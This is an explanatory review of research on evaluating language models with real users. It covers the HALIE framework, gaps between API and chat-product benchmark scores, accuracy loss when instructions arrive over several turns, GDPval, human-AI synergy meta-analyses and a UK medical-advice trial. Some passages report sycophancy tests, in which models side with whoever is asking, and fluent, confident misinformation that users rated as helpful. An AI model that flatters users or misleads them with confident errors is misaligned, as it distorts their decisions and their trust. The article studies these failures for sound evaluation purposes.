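# Evaluating and designing language models for real-world human use: the open challenges

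## What changes when a person is part of the test

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to what a person types. Researchers and developers mostly compare them with single-turn benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers once each, with no person involved except perhaps a grader. These tests are cheap and repeatable, but people rarely use models that way. They ask, read, ask again, fix what came back and then use the result, and whether they end up better off depends on all of those steps. Evaluating a model for human use therefore means measuring the whole process, and designing one means building the model and the software around it so that the process goes well.

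### One email, from need to result

Suppose an illustrator gets a third of their income from one client, who is two months late paying an invoice. The illustrator wants to be paid without losing the client, and asks a language model for help writing an email to them.

A benchmark could partly cover this with an item such as "Write a polite but firm email about an overdue invoice". The model would write one email, and a grader would score it for tone and clarity. The leading models of 2026 would probably all score well, but the score would measure only one of the seven steps.

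The illustrator needs an email that takes account of things only the illustrator knows: the client's bookkeeper left in the spring, and last week the client promised by phone to pay on Friday. The prompt, "firm but friendly email, late invoice", leaves out most of what matters. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a paper about the short waits while an AI system works, describes this as normal, since people state their intent in high-level prompts that leave much unspecified. It cites studies of machine-made charts in which the model filled such gaps with consequential choices that the user did not notice. In the illustrator's email, such a choice might be a sentence threatening a late fee.

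A benchmark scores only the model's reply, and the reply it scores is to its own tidy prompt rather than the illustrator's vague one. The illustrator then has to read the draft and spot the late fee. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) studied records of people using models to answer quiz questions and found that they could easily dismiss an absurd answer but were susceptible to subtler inventions, such as made-up poll results. Showing readers more text doesn't always help. One experiment cited in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* found that long displays of a model's reasoning can make users perform worse and misjudge how well they did.

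Next, the illustrator edits the draft, cutting the fee, mentioning the Friday promise and softening the opening. If this takes longer than writing the email from scratch, the model has slowed the illustrator down, however good its draft. The illustrator then acts by sending the email, deciding to phone after all, or putting it off until Monday. The result comes last. The client pays and either commissions another job or goes elsewhere, and the chat log usually won't show which.

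Getting paid and keeping the client are the *user outcome*, meaning what changes for the person because they used the model. Such outcomes take time to appear and are hard to record, so researchers and companies often use a *proxy measure* instead, something easy to log that they hope moves with the outcome. A thumbs-up on the draft is a proxy measure, but the illustrator could give one to an email that then loses the client.

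*Joint performance* is how well a person and a model do a task together, rather than separately. The illustrator's edited version may be better than both the raw draft and anything the illustrator would have written unaided, or it may be worse than the draft because an edit introduced the wrong invoice number. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same person or task without the model. The illustrator might have phoned the client and been paid the same afternoon. *Ecological validity* is how well a test result predicts behaviour in the setting where people use the system. A study that pays strangers to chase imaginary invoices has low ecological validity if they accept drafts that no one would send at the risk of losing a real client.

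### Lee's dissertation

Mina Lee's Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Designing and evaluating language models for human interaction* (2023), addresses this gap. Lee wrote that most language models "are not optimized for, nor are they evaluated on, real-world usage". The dissertation addresses both problems. One part concerns training; another describes CoAuthor, a platform that records people writing with a model's suggestions; and a third sets out a general framework for evaluation.

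Most models generate text from left to right, but writers go back and change the middle. In the interview *On the subjectivity of human-language model interactions*, Lee recalled hearing of someone who asked ChatGPT to change one passage of an abstract and got back new text from that point on. Lee's work on training addressed this mismatch by turning ordinary text into exercises that taught an existing model to fill a gap using the words on both sides of it.

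An earlier project shows why a fixed set of training examples represents users poorly. *Research Statement* (Lee, 2022) describes an autocomplete system that turned a few keywords into a full sentence. People who use such a system learn to type fewer keywords, so examples that annotators write in advance no longer match what users type. Lee treated the problem as a cooperative game between person and system, and trained the system on two competing goals, minimizing typing and minimizing wrong guesses. In a user study, it produced usable sentences 90% of the time and cut typing time by nearly half.

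### How HALIE works

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduces a framework called Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation (HALIE). It starts from the premise that people use a system rather than a bare model. The system consists of the model, a screen with boxes and buttons, and the logic that controls what text goes to the model and how the answer comes back.

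At any moment the system is in a state *s*, roughly everything on the screen plus any hidden history. The user takes an action *a*, such as typing a letter or clicking "send". If the action calls for the model, the system builds a prompt from the current state, then fetches and displays one or more completions, which gives the next state. Otherwise it only updates the screen. The *interaction trace* records what the user and the model did as a time-ordered list, (*s*₁, *a*₁), (*s*₂, *a*₂) and so on until the user stops.

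The software between the user and the model can affect the results, and it is easy to overlook. In HALIE's crossword task, the user could see the whole chat, but the system passed only the latest message to the model. A follow-up such as "no, shorter than that" would have reached the model without any context, so a poor result could be the fault of the system rather than the model.

HALIE then sorts measurements along three dimensions. The target can be the final output or the whole process. The perspective can be an outside judge's or the user's. The criterion can be quality, such as accuracy, or preference, meaning whether people like it. Two options on each dimension make eight kinds of measurement, and a standard benchmark covers one.

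| Target | Perspective | Criterion | A measure from HALIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Outside judge | Quality | Accuracy of quiz answers (the benchmark's cell) |
| Output | Outside judge | Preference | How interesting a metaphor is |
| Output | User | Quality | Whether a summary fits its document |
| Output | User | Preference | Satisfaction with one's own metaphors |
| Process | Outside judge | Quality | Number of queries per quiz question |
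| Process | Outside judge | Preference | Number of queries during a crossword |
| Process | User | Quality | How helpful the assistant was |
| Process | User | Preference | Enjoyment |

The number of queries a person makes can be a good or bad sign, depending on why they are using the assistant. On a quiz, fewer queries suggest that the person found the answer quickly. People also do crosswords for fun, so more queries there suggest that they enjoyed using the assistant.

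### What happened when people used the models

Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 traces from paid online workers on five tasks: chatting about a social situation, answering a multiple-choice quiz, solving a crossword, correcting machine-written summaries and writing metaphorical sentences. They compared four models: Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3; TextDavinci, a version with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests; TextBabbage, a much smaller instruction-tuned model; and Jumbo, from AI21 Labs. The team gathered the data in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and by October 2023 Stanford CRFM had called the models outdated. Their scores don't indicate what a model can do in 2026, but the relation between the different scores is still worth knowing.

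The quiz used 30 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Each of 342 people answered half their questions with one of the models and half without help. The unassisted half gives an estimate of how they would have scored on the other half without a model. The overall results were unsurprising. People generally scored higher with a model than without one, and those who used TextDavinci got 69% right, compared with 48% to 54% for the other models.

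In some subjects, the models ranked differently when people used them than when they answered alone. On nutrition, TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four models alone, yet people working with it tied for the best score. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the most accurate alone and Jumbo the least, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. In that subject, TextDavinci and Davinci were also both more accurate alone than when people used them. The team guesses that people used the models to look up relevant facts instead of asking for the answer outright. However, each subject had only six questions, and the team describes the reversals as a minority of its results. These reversals show that a ranking can change once people are involved, but provide little evidence of how often it does.

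The crossword result is more troubling because it concerns user ratings, the measure that companies find easiest to collect. Players rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles. But they filled in significantly more correct letters with it on only one puzzle, and on another they did worse with both instruction-tuned models. Players with TextBabbage had the lowest letter accuracy, 47% compared with 55% for players with Davinci, but they rated their assistant more helpful than the Davinci players rated theirs. The team hypothesizes that fluent, confident misinformation feels like help. For example, one player received an answer from TextBabbage saying that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup. Every player had one of the four models, so the study doesn't show whether players would have done better with no assistant.

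Users and outside judges also disagreed about the summaries. The judges found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the source document, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. But the users who corrected the summaries found TextDavinci's the most helpful starting point and changed them least, by about 12 words each, compared with 16 for TextBabbage's. TextBabbage tended to copy long passages from the document, which kept its summaries consistent with the source but didn't make them good first drafts.

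In the chat task, users rated TextDavinci best on most measures, including fluency and making sense, but they were just as inclined to keep talking to Davinci, whose replies were more specific to what they had said. When told "I have a cat", TextDavinci asked for the cat's name in all five replies the team sampled, while Davinci's replies were odder and more varied. Lee suggested in *On the subjectivity of human-language model interactions* that users might prefer an older, more specific version of a model to a newer, more cautious one for the same reason.

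People also changed their prompts as they went along, which a test with fixed prompts cannot capture. Quiz-takers began by typing questions, then moved towards whatever phrasing worked. One Davinci user switched from "what causes cancer?" to "cancer is caused by...", which suited a model that was better at continuing text than answering questions. Stanford CRFM raised the concern that a short study's ranking might not hold after months, once users have learned how each model behaves.

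It is unclear how far these findings apply to later models. Lee and colleagues speculated that the gap between solo and interactive performance had probably narrowed, because developers had begun to tune models for chat. But in 2023, Stanford CRFM found that ChatGPT and Llama 2 repeated several of the old models' wrong answers in a better tone and with more explanation. Lee and colleagues also warned that paid online workers have different incentives from real users. Only new experiments with current models can show how wide the gap is now.

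### From replies to delegated work

HALIE's systems produced a suggestion or a reply and then waited for the user. Since then, more use has shifted to agents, which are models with tools that let them open files, run code or send messages, and which can work for a long time between instructions. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Its weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and the share of individual users who gave it at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. But chat is still the usual case, since fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

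People who use agents are stepping in less often for the amount of work done. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent Claude Code's very longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 13% in March.

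Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate of newcomers. But they also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They had moved from routinely approving steps to watching the agent and stopping it. Longer tasks still needed people too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

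Each prompt now sets off more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had around four exchanges, and each prompt led to about ten actions. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. An omission in the prompt therefore affects several actions before anyone sees the consequences. If the illustrator gives an agent access to the mailbox and the instruction "get this invoice paid", the agent may find the old correspondence by itself, but it cannot find the phone call. Unless the illustrator has asked to approve the email first, nobody does the reading and editing that caught the late fee. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agents' actions to be irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example.

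None of the studies compared the same job with and without a given intervention, so the claim that interventions matter more is an inference from these counts. Longer records also don't show the outcome for the user. Anthropic's strictest measure of success required hard evidence in the session, such as passing tests or committed code, but Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

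## Tests of the model without a user

When a company releases a model, the first evidence about it is usually a list of benchmark scores. A score is the share of a fixed list of questions that one model, set up in one particular way, answered correctly. Concluding that the model will help people requires assuming much more. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sort these assumptions using three terms from research on ecological validity. *Content* is what goes into the model, *task* is what the model has to do with it, and *context* is the setting of the exchange.

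For the illustrator with the late invoice, the content is a six-word prompt, the task is getting paid without losing a client, and the context is a chat app with settings the illustrator has never looked at. A benchmark item about a polite reminder email could differ in all three. Context is the easiest of the three to study because the benchmark questions can stay the same.

### The chat product and the programming interface

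Researchers mostly test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and collect the reply. The public mostly uses chat websites and apps, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters, search tools or a memory of earlier chats. Wang and colleagues asked whether a score from the API holds for the chat product.

Between March and May 2026, the team sent each prompt five times by each route to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The prompts came from nine benchmarks. Six cover general knowledge and reasoning, and the other three cover social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, which here means siding with whoever is asking.

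Much of the team's effort went into ruling out mundane explanations. For each company, they used new accounts on the same subscription plan. They turned off memory and personalization, and entered every prompt into an empty chat in a clean browser. They switched off web search and other tools for ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so they added an instruction not to search. Because companies can update their models at any time, the software held each question until every session was ready, then sent it by all routes within seconds. It also stripped the formatting from the chat replies so the same grading program could score both sets.

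All seven systems were less accurate in the chat product than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points and by 3.4 on average. They were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the chat product, compared with 96.9% through the API. These differences are small, but so are many of the improvements that companies announce. GPT-5.4 Thinking's drop in accuracy from the API to the chat product was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when the team tested both through the API.

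Some individual gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the sycophancy test in the chat product than through the API. This test gives the model a post from someone asking whether they behaved badly, and a rewritten version with the moral position reversed, and counts how often the model takes the writer's side both times. On a few tests, scores were better in the chat product. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, scored worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking on the bias test through the API but better in the chat product.

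That reversal is typical when scores are close together. On MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the ranking through the API was almost unrelated to the ranking in the chat products (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 means the same order). On the factual reliability test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the order barely changed (0.96). Leaderboard readers can therefore put some trust in a large lead but very little in a small one.

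Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat product, using the settings that outsiders can change. They added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions. This lowered consistency to roughly the chat level, but the average absolute accuracy gap between the API and chat only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4 in the five systems they could test. Changing how much randomness the model uses made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight trials, and changing how long it reasons made a difference in one of eight.

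The study's main weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly which model answers in the chat window. The team matched products to API models using names and documentation. If a company serves a cheaper variant in its app, part of the gap comes from the difference between models rather than from hidden instructions or filters. This matters little to users, who get the weaker answers either way, but it means the study shows that API scores are higher than chat scores without showing why. The team also tested only one subscription plan per company and used ordinary benchmark questions in fresh chats, so the gap could be quite different in a long, messy conversation.

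### One instruction split over several messages

People's requests often leave out information that a benchmark question would include from the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a model receives the same information in pieces. In one example, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. The split version first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives one fact per message, with the melting last. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so the correct answer is five, and the model has to abandon its earlier answer to reach it.

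The team took 90 to 120 instructions from existing benchmarks for each of six kinds of task: Python code, database queries, commands for other software, maths, table captions, and summaries with citations. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had the full instruction and released at most one piece per message, choosing whichever piece suited the conversation, so the model being tested could get a relevant fact by asking a sensible question. A conversation ended when the tested model got the answer right or the pieces ran out.

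The scoring favoured the split conversations, as Laban and colleagues (2026) note in the conference version of the paper, because a model got credit for its best attempt across all the turns, whereas the complete instruction allowed only one attempt. Even so, across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths.

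The team also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. Performance stayed at 95% of the original, so the drop came mainly from spreading the pieces over several messages, not from rewording them.

Most of that damage was to reliability. The team ran each instruction ten times. A model's good runs, at the 90th percentile, were only about 16% worse in the split version, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to around 50 points for the same instruction. The models could often still do the task, but a user could not have relied on them to do it.

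The team traced the failures to several behaviors. Models attempted a full answer too early, guessed the missing details, and then built on their own wrong attempts. Their long replies added more assumptions. Two models designed to reason at length before answering did no better than the rest. Telling a model in advance that information would arrive gradually raised scores by about 1%. Having the user repeat everything said so far in each message helped more but did not close the gap. Laban and colleagues recommend that users whose chat has gone wrong collect their requirements into one message and start again.

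They describe the experiment as a stress test and expect larger losses with real users, because their simulated user always supplied every fact and never gave up or changed the goal. But the losses could also be smaller. A real person who reads "three hours" might notice at once that the answer ignores the melting. People can also give most of the facts in their first message, which the script never did. The experiment shows that the models had a weakness, but not how often it affects real users.

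The experiment is also limited to models from 2025 and earlier. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team tested newer models, the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The newer models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) ran the same 627 instructions on newer and older models. When the instructions came in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a buyer could not have picked the steadier model from scores on complete instructions alone. Across tasks, losses were large for software commands and database queries and small for summaries.

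Li and colleagues also tested the idea that models are misled by their own earlier replies. They replayed the recorded conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, with a gain of 22.3 points on software commands and a loss of 13.3 on code. The loss on code was presumably because an early draft of a program often contains work worth keeping. On tasks marked right or wrong, replacing the replies corrected about half of the failures but also caused about 15% of the successes to fail, so removing the model's earlier replies isn't enough to fix the problem.

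Products that search a collection of documents before answering have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) split 750 questions that each required several facts across several messages, and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. In some systems the conversational wording led to worse searches, while in others the search found the right documents but the model failed to combine them. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points in conversation.

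Scores can fall in longer dialogues for reasons other than this effect. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the follow-ups are different requests from the opening ones, and the automated judge did not have the tool results from earlier in the dialogue, so it could mark a model down for correctly reusing them. The paper therefore does not attribute the drop to the conversation.

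On this evidence, newer models are less prone to the problem but still have it. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the loss in those models is unknown.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

A test can have realistic wording and still set a task that no one needs done. Several groups have tried to fix this by basing their tests on real jobs. The best known of these tests is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a document of steps and a set of screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

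To score a model, OpenAI shows other experts in the same occupation the request and its files, and asks them to rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour, and experts who grade the same pair agree 71% of the time. In the 2025 results, which cover a public subset of 220 tasks, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work experts judged as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In the *GDPval* results presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the top model reached roughly 74%.

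A more recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, instead uses Elo ratings, which order contestants by their results against each other, as in chess. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. By this measure the leading models are very close, but the ratings don't show how often an expert would choose their work over a professional's.

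The 74% figure suggests that models can now do a good deal of professional work. It doesn't follow that a professional who uses one saves a similar share of their time, and Patwardhan and colleagues calculated why. Suppose an expert asks a model for the work, reviews it, and does the whole job personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time for review, *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's, and *H* is the time the expert would need alone. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. The table shows how much faster than an unaided expert each arrangement would be.

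| Model | Wins against the professional | Model's working time only | Try once, then redo if needed | Keep trying until it is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its files 90 times as fast as a person, but a person who tried it once would have finished only 12% faster. With GPT-4o, they would have finished later than without it. These models are old now, but the formula also gives a ceiling for better ones. A model as quick as GPT-5 that won every comparison would make the expert only about three and a half times as fast, because someone would still have to spend 109 minutes reading its output. Further gains beyond that would have to come from work that is quicker to check, or from people deciding not to check it.

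Nobody in this calculation did a job with a model's help. The calculation understates the model's usefulness by assuming that the expert throws away any draft that doesn't beat a professional's, when many such drafts would be usable or quick to fix. But it assumes that the expert always recognizes bad work, which overstates the model's usefulness. It also leaves out the damage that serious mistakes can do. When experts re-examined the cases that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

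GDPval's prompts also limit its realism, because they explain where to find the data and what the result should look like. Experts judged 89% of the tasks well specified. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving the model to infer the rest. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to figure out the context. They also left out jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge, private software or talking to other people, which must exclude much of an experienced employee's daily work.

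Using real transactions doesn't avoid this problem. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers turned each job post into a checklist of 5 to 20 requirements and graded the models' work against it. To make this possible, *UpBench* included only simple, clearly described jobs with a fixed price. Partly for privacy, the freelancers also worked without the original messages between client and contractor, in which a client would have asked for corrections or changed their mind about the job.

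### Code that passes its tests

Programming is easier to test than most work because a computer can check part of the result. SWE-bench, for years the standard benchmark for coding models, uses problems that people reported in public software projects. The model gets the report and the project's files and writes a change, which counts as correct if it passes the project's automated tests.

Those tests only check what the program does. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, also care whether they can read the new code, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it will cause problems later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review changes that AI agents had written and that had already passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes.

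Newer benchmarks are meant to include this judgement in their scores. *FrontierCode 2.0*, from the coding company Cognition (October 2026), grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. This kind of grade is closer to what a project needs than a passed test, but it doesn't measure how long a maintainer takes to decide, or whether a few comments would have been enough to fix a rejected change.

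SWE-bench tests models on other people's projects. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) lists what the benchmark leaves out of a developer's working day, including private code the model has never seen, a team's own written instructions, and a dozen add-ons that can distract the model. The article argues that scores rise faster than usefulness because companies train models to do well on the benchmarks that help sell them. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure the gap. Its advice, which doesn't depend on this argument, is to write five to ten tasks from one's own work and run the candidate models on them.

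### Teaching tasks and what pupils learn

An expert can judge code or office work by looking at it. Teaching is harder to judge, because it is meant to make children learn, and a lesson can look excellent without doing so. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared leading models on benchmarks, on tasks from the teaching of schoolchildren, and on how well their work achieved the purpose of those tasks.

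The models' behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' behaviour than with human experts'. It matched measures of teaching quality poorly, and what the models favoured was often associated with pupils learning less. This correlation doesn't show that children taught with a model's help learn less, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose a model for a school by its benchmark scores.

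A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several judges and take the majority answer. Hardy and Kim tried accepting only unanimous answers and, separately, giving more weight to models with better benchmark scores. Both methods made the mismatch with learning worse. Voting cancels out errors when models make different ones, but these models largely made the same ones. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the measured error. Hardy and Kim suggest that much of the remainder arises because developers train all such models on similar text. If so, a school that switched from one leading model to another would mostly get the same errors.

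### What a score is good for, and who is missing

Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat. Laban and colleagues ran their 200,000 conversations for about $5,000, and it would be hard to collect that many with real people even for $500,000. Researchers could also give the same instructions to new models a year later, which is the only reason we know that the loss from splitting the instructions has shrunk. Experiments with people are slow to organize, and the models they test have often been replaced by the time the results are published.

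Benchmarks can also detect large changes in ability. On GDPval, the best model's share of wins and ties rose by more than 25 points in well under a year. That is far more than the 3.4-point gap between an API and a chat product, and it matters even though the test has no user. According to Microsoft, a score can rule out models that are clearly too weak and warn that a new version has got worse. This seems about right, because a model that can't do a task when given a perfect brief is unlikely to do it for a user who explains it poorly.

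The reverse doesn't hold, even when the tasks are more realistic. In GDPval, someone has already worked out what needs doing and written it down. No user has to decide whether a question from the model is worth answering, or gets tired of correcting it. GDPval has a human baseline, which most benchmarks lack, but the baseline is a professional working alone, so it doesn't show how well the same professional would do with the model. Researchers have begun to add users to tests, with a simulated customer in tau-bench and real people in ChatBench and an experiment on medical advice.

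Even the graders have advantages that users lack. They are experts, they have over an hour, and they see the model's work next to another version of the same job. If one budget includes shipping costs and the other doesn't, the omission is hard to miss. The illustrator has a single draft of an email, with the late fee in the third sentence, and nothing to compare it to.

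## Experiments in which people do a task with a model

The illustrator can't tell whether the model's draft is better than the email they would have written without it. Researchers can answer that question for a group of people by randomly assigning some to write the email alone and others to write it with the model, then comparing the results. They can also have the model write the email alone, which shows whether the people contributed anything.

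### Better than the person, or better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two things people may mean when they say that a person and an AI "work well together". *Human augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than a person alone. *Human-AI synergy* means that the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone.

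In one experiment reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so people would have done better by copying its answer every time. When the task was to identify birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task.

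Their paper is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on older kinds of AI than language models. To put different tasks on one scale, the team used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

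where the standard deviation is a measure of how much individual scores vary. Compared with people alone, the combinations had a *g* of 0.64, a medium to large gain. Compared with the better of the person and the AI, they had a *g* of −0.23, a small loss. The losses came in tasks where people chose between set options. Where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was a gain of 0.19, but this came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

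Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. This time AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better on average than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. The combinations again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.35.

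There is much less evidence for the loss than for the gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, so most experimenters in this field can't tell whether adding a person made the AI's results better or worse. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of the job. This is promising, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

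*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the earlier analysis, points out that synergy is well documented when independent human and AI judgments are combined by calculation. Researchers know much less about when it occurs among people who see the AI's answer and decide what to do with it.

When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, that isn't always a reason to remove the person. An illustrator who has to approve whatever goes to the client cares about augmentation, which means doing better with the AI than without it. Synergy, which means the two together do better than either alone, matters to someone who could hand over the whole job.

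### A trial of medical advice

Many people now ask chatbots about their symptoms before they see a doctor. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario that Bean and colleagues print, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, such as what the student was studying, so participants had to work out what to mention. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

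The team assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups each used one model, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of the NHS, Britain's health service. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 answers per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. The list counted as correct if at least one condition matched the doctors' list.

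| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User lists one at the end | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

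GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of conversations when users described the scenario to it. Relaying the scenario through users therefore lowered the rate by 29 points. Fewer than 34.5% of users then listed a relevant condition, so the rate fell by at least another 31 points between the model's replies and the users' answers.

Users were only slightly better at choosing among the models' suggestions than they would have been by picking at random. Across the three groups, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were on the doctors' list. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were on the doctors' list.

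Some of the second drop occurs because someone who lists fewer conditions has fewer chances of a match. But the control group answered under the same rule, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right care, which would matter more to a real patient than the name of the condition. About 43% of all answers on care were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Bean and colleagues write on their website that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for choosing care.

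### What went wrong in the conversations

The team read 30 transcripts by hand, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Laban and colleagues' experiment could not capture this because their simulated user never gave up.

The models also made mistakes. In two cases, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on one unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model told a participant in Britain to call part of a US phone number and then to call the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly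 advised to seek emergency care.

Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them. Others noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how often these things happen.

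In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, study co-author Adam Mahdi summed up the result as "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." It is a doctor's job to ask about what the patient hasn't mentioned, though this summary makes the difficulty sound like the users' problem.

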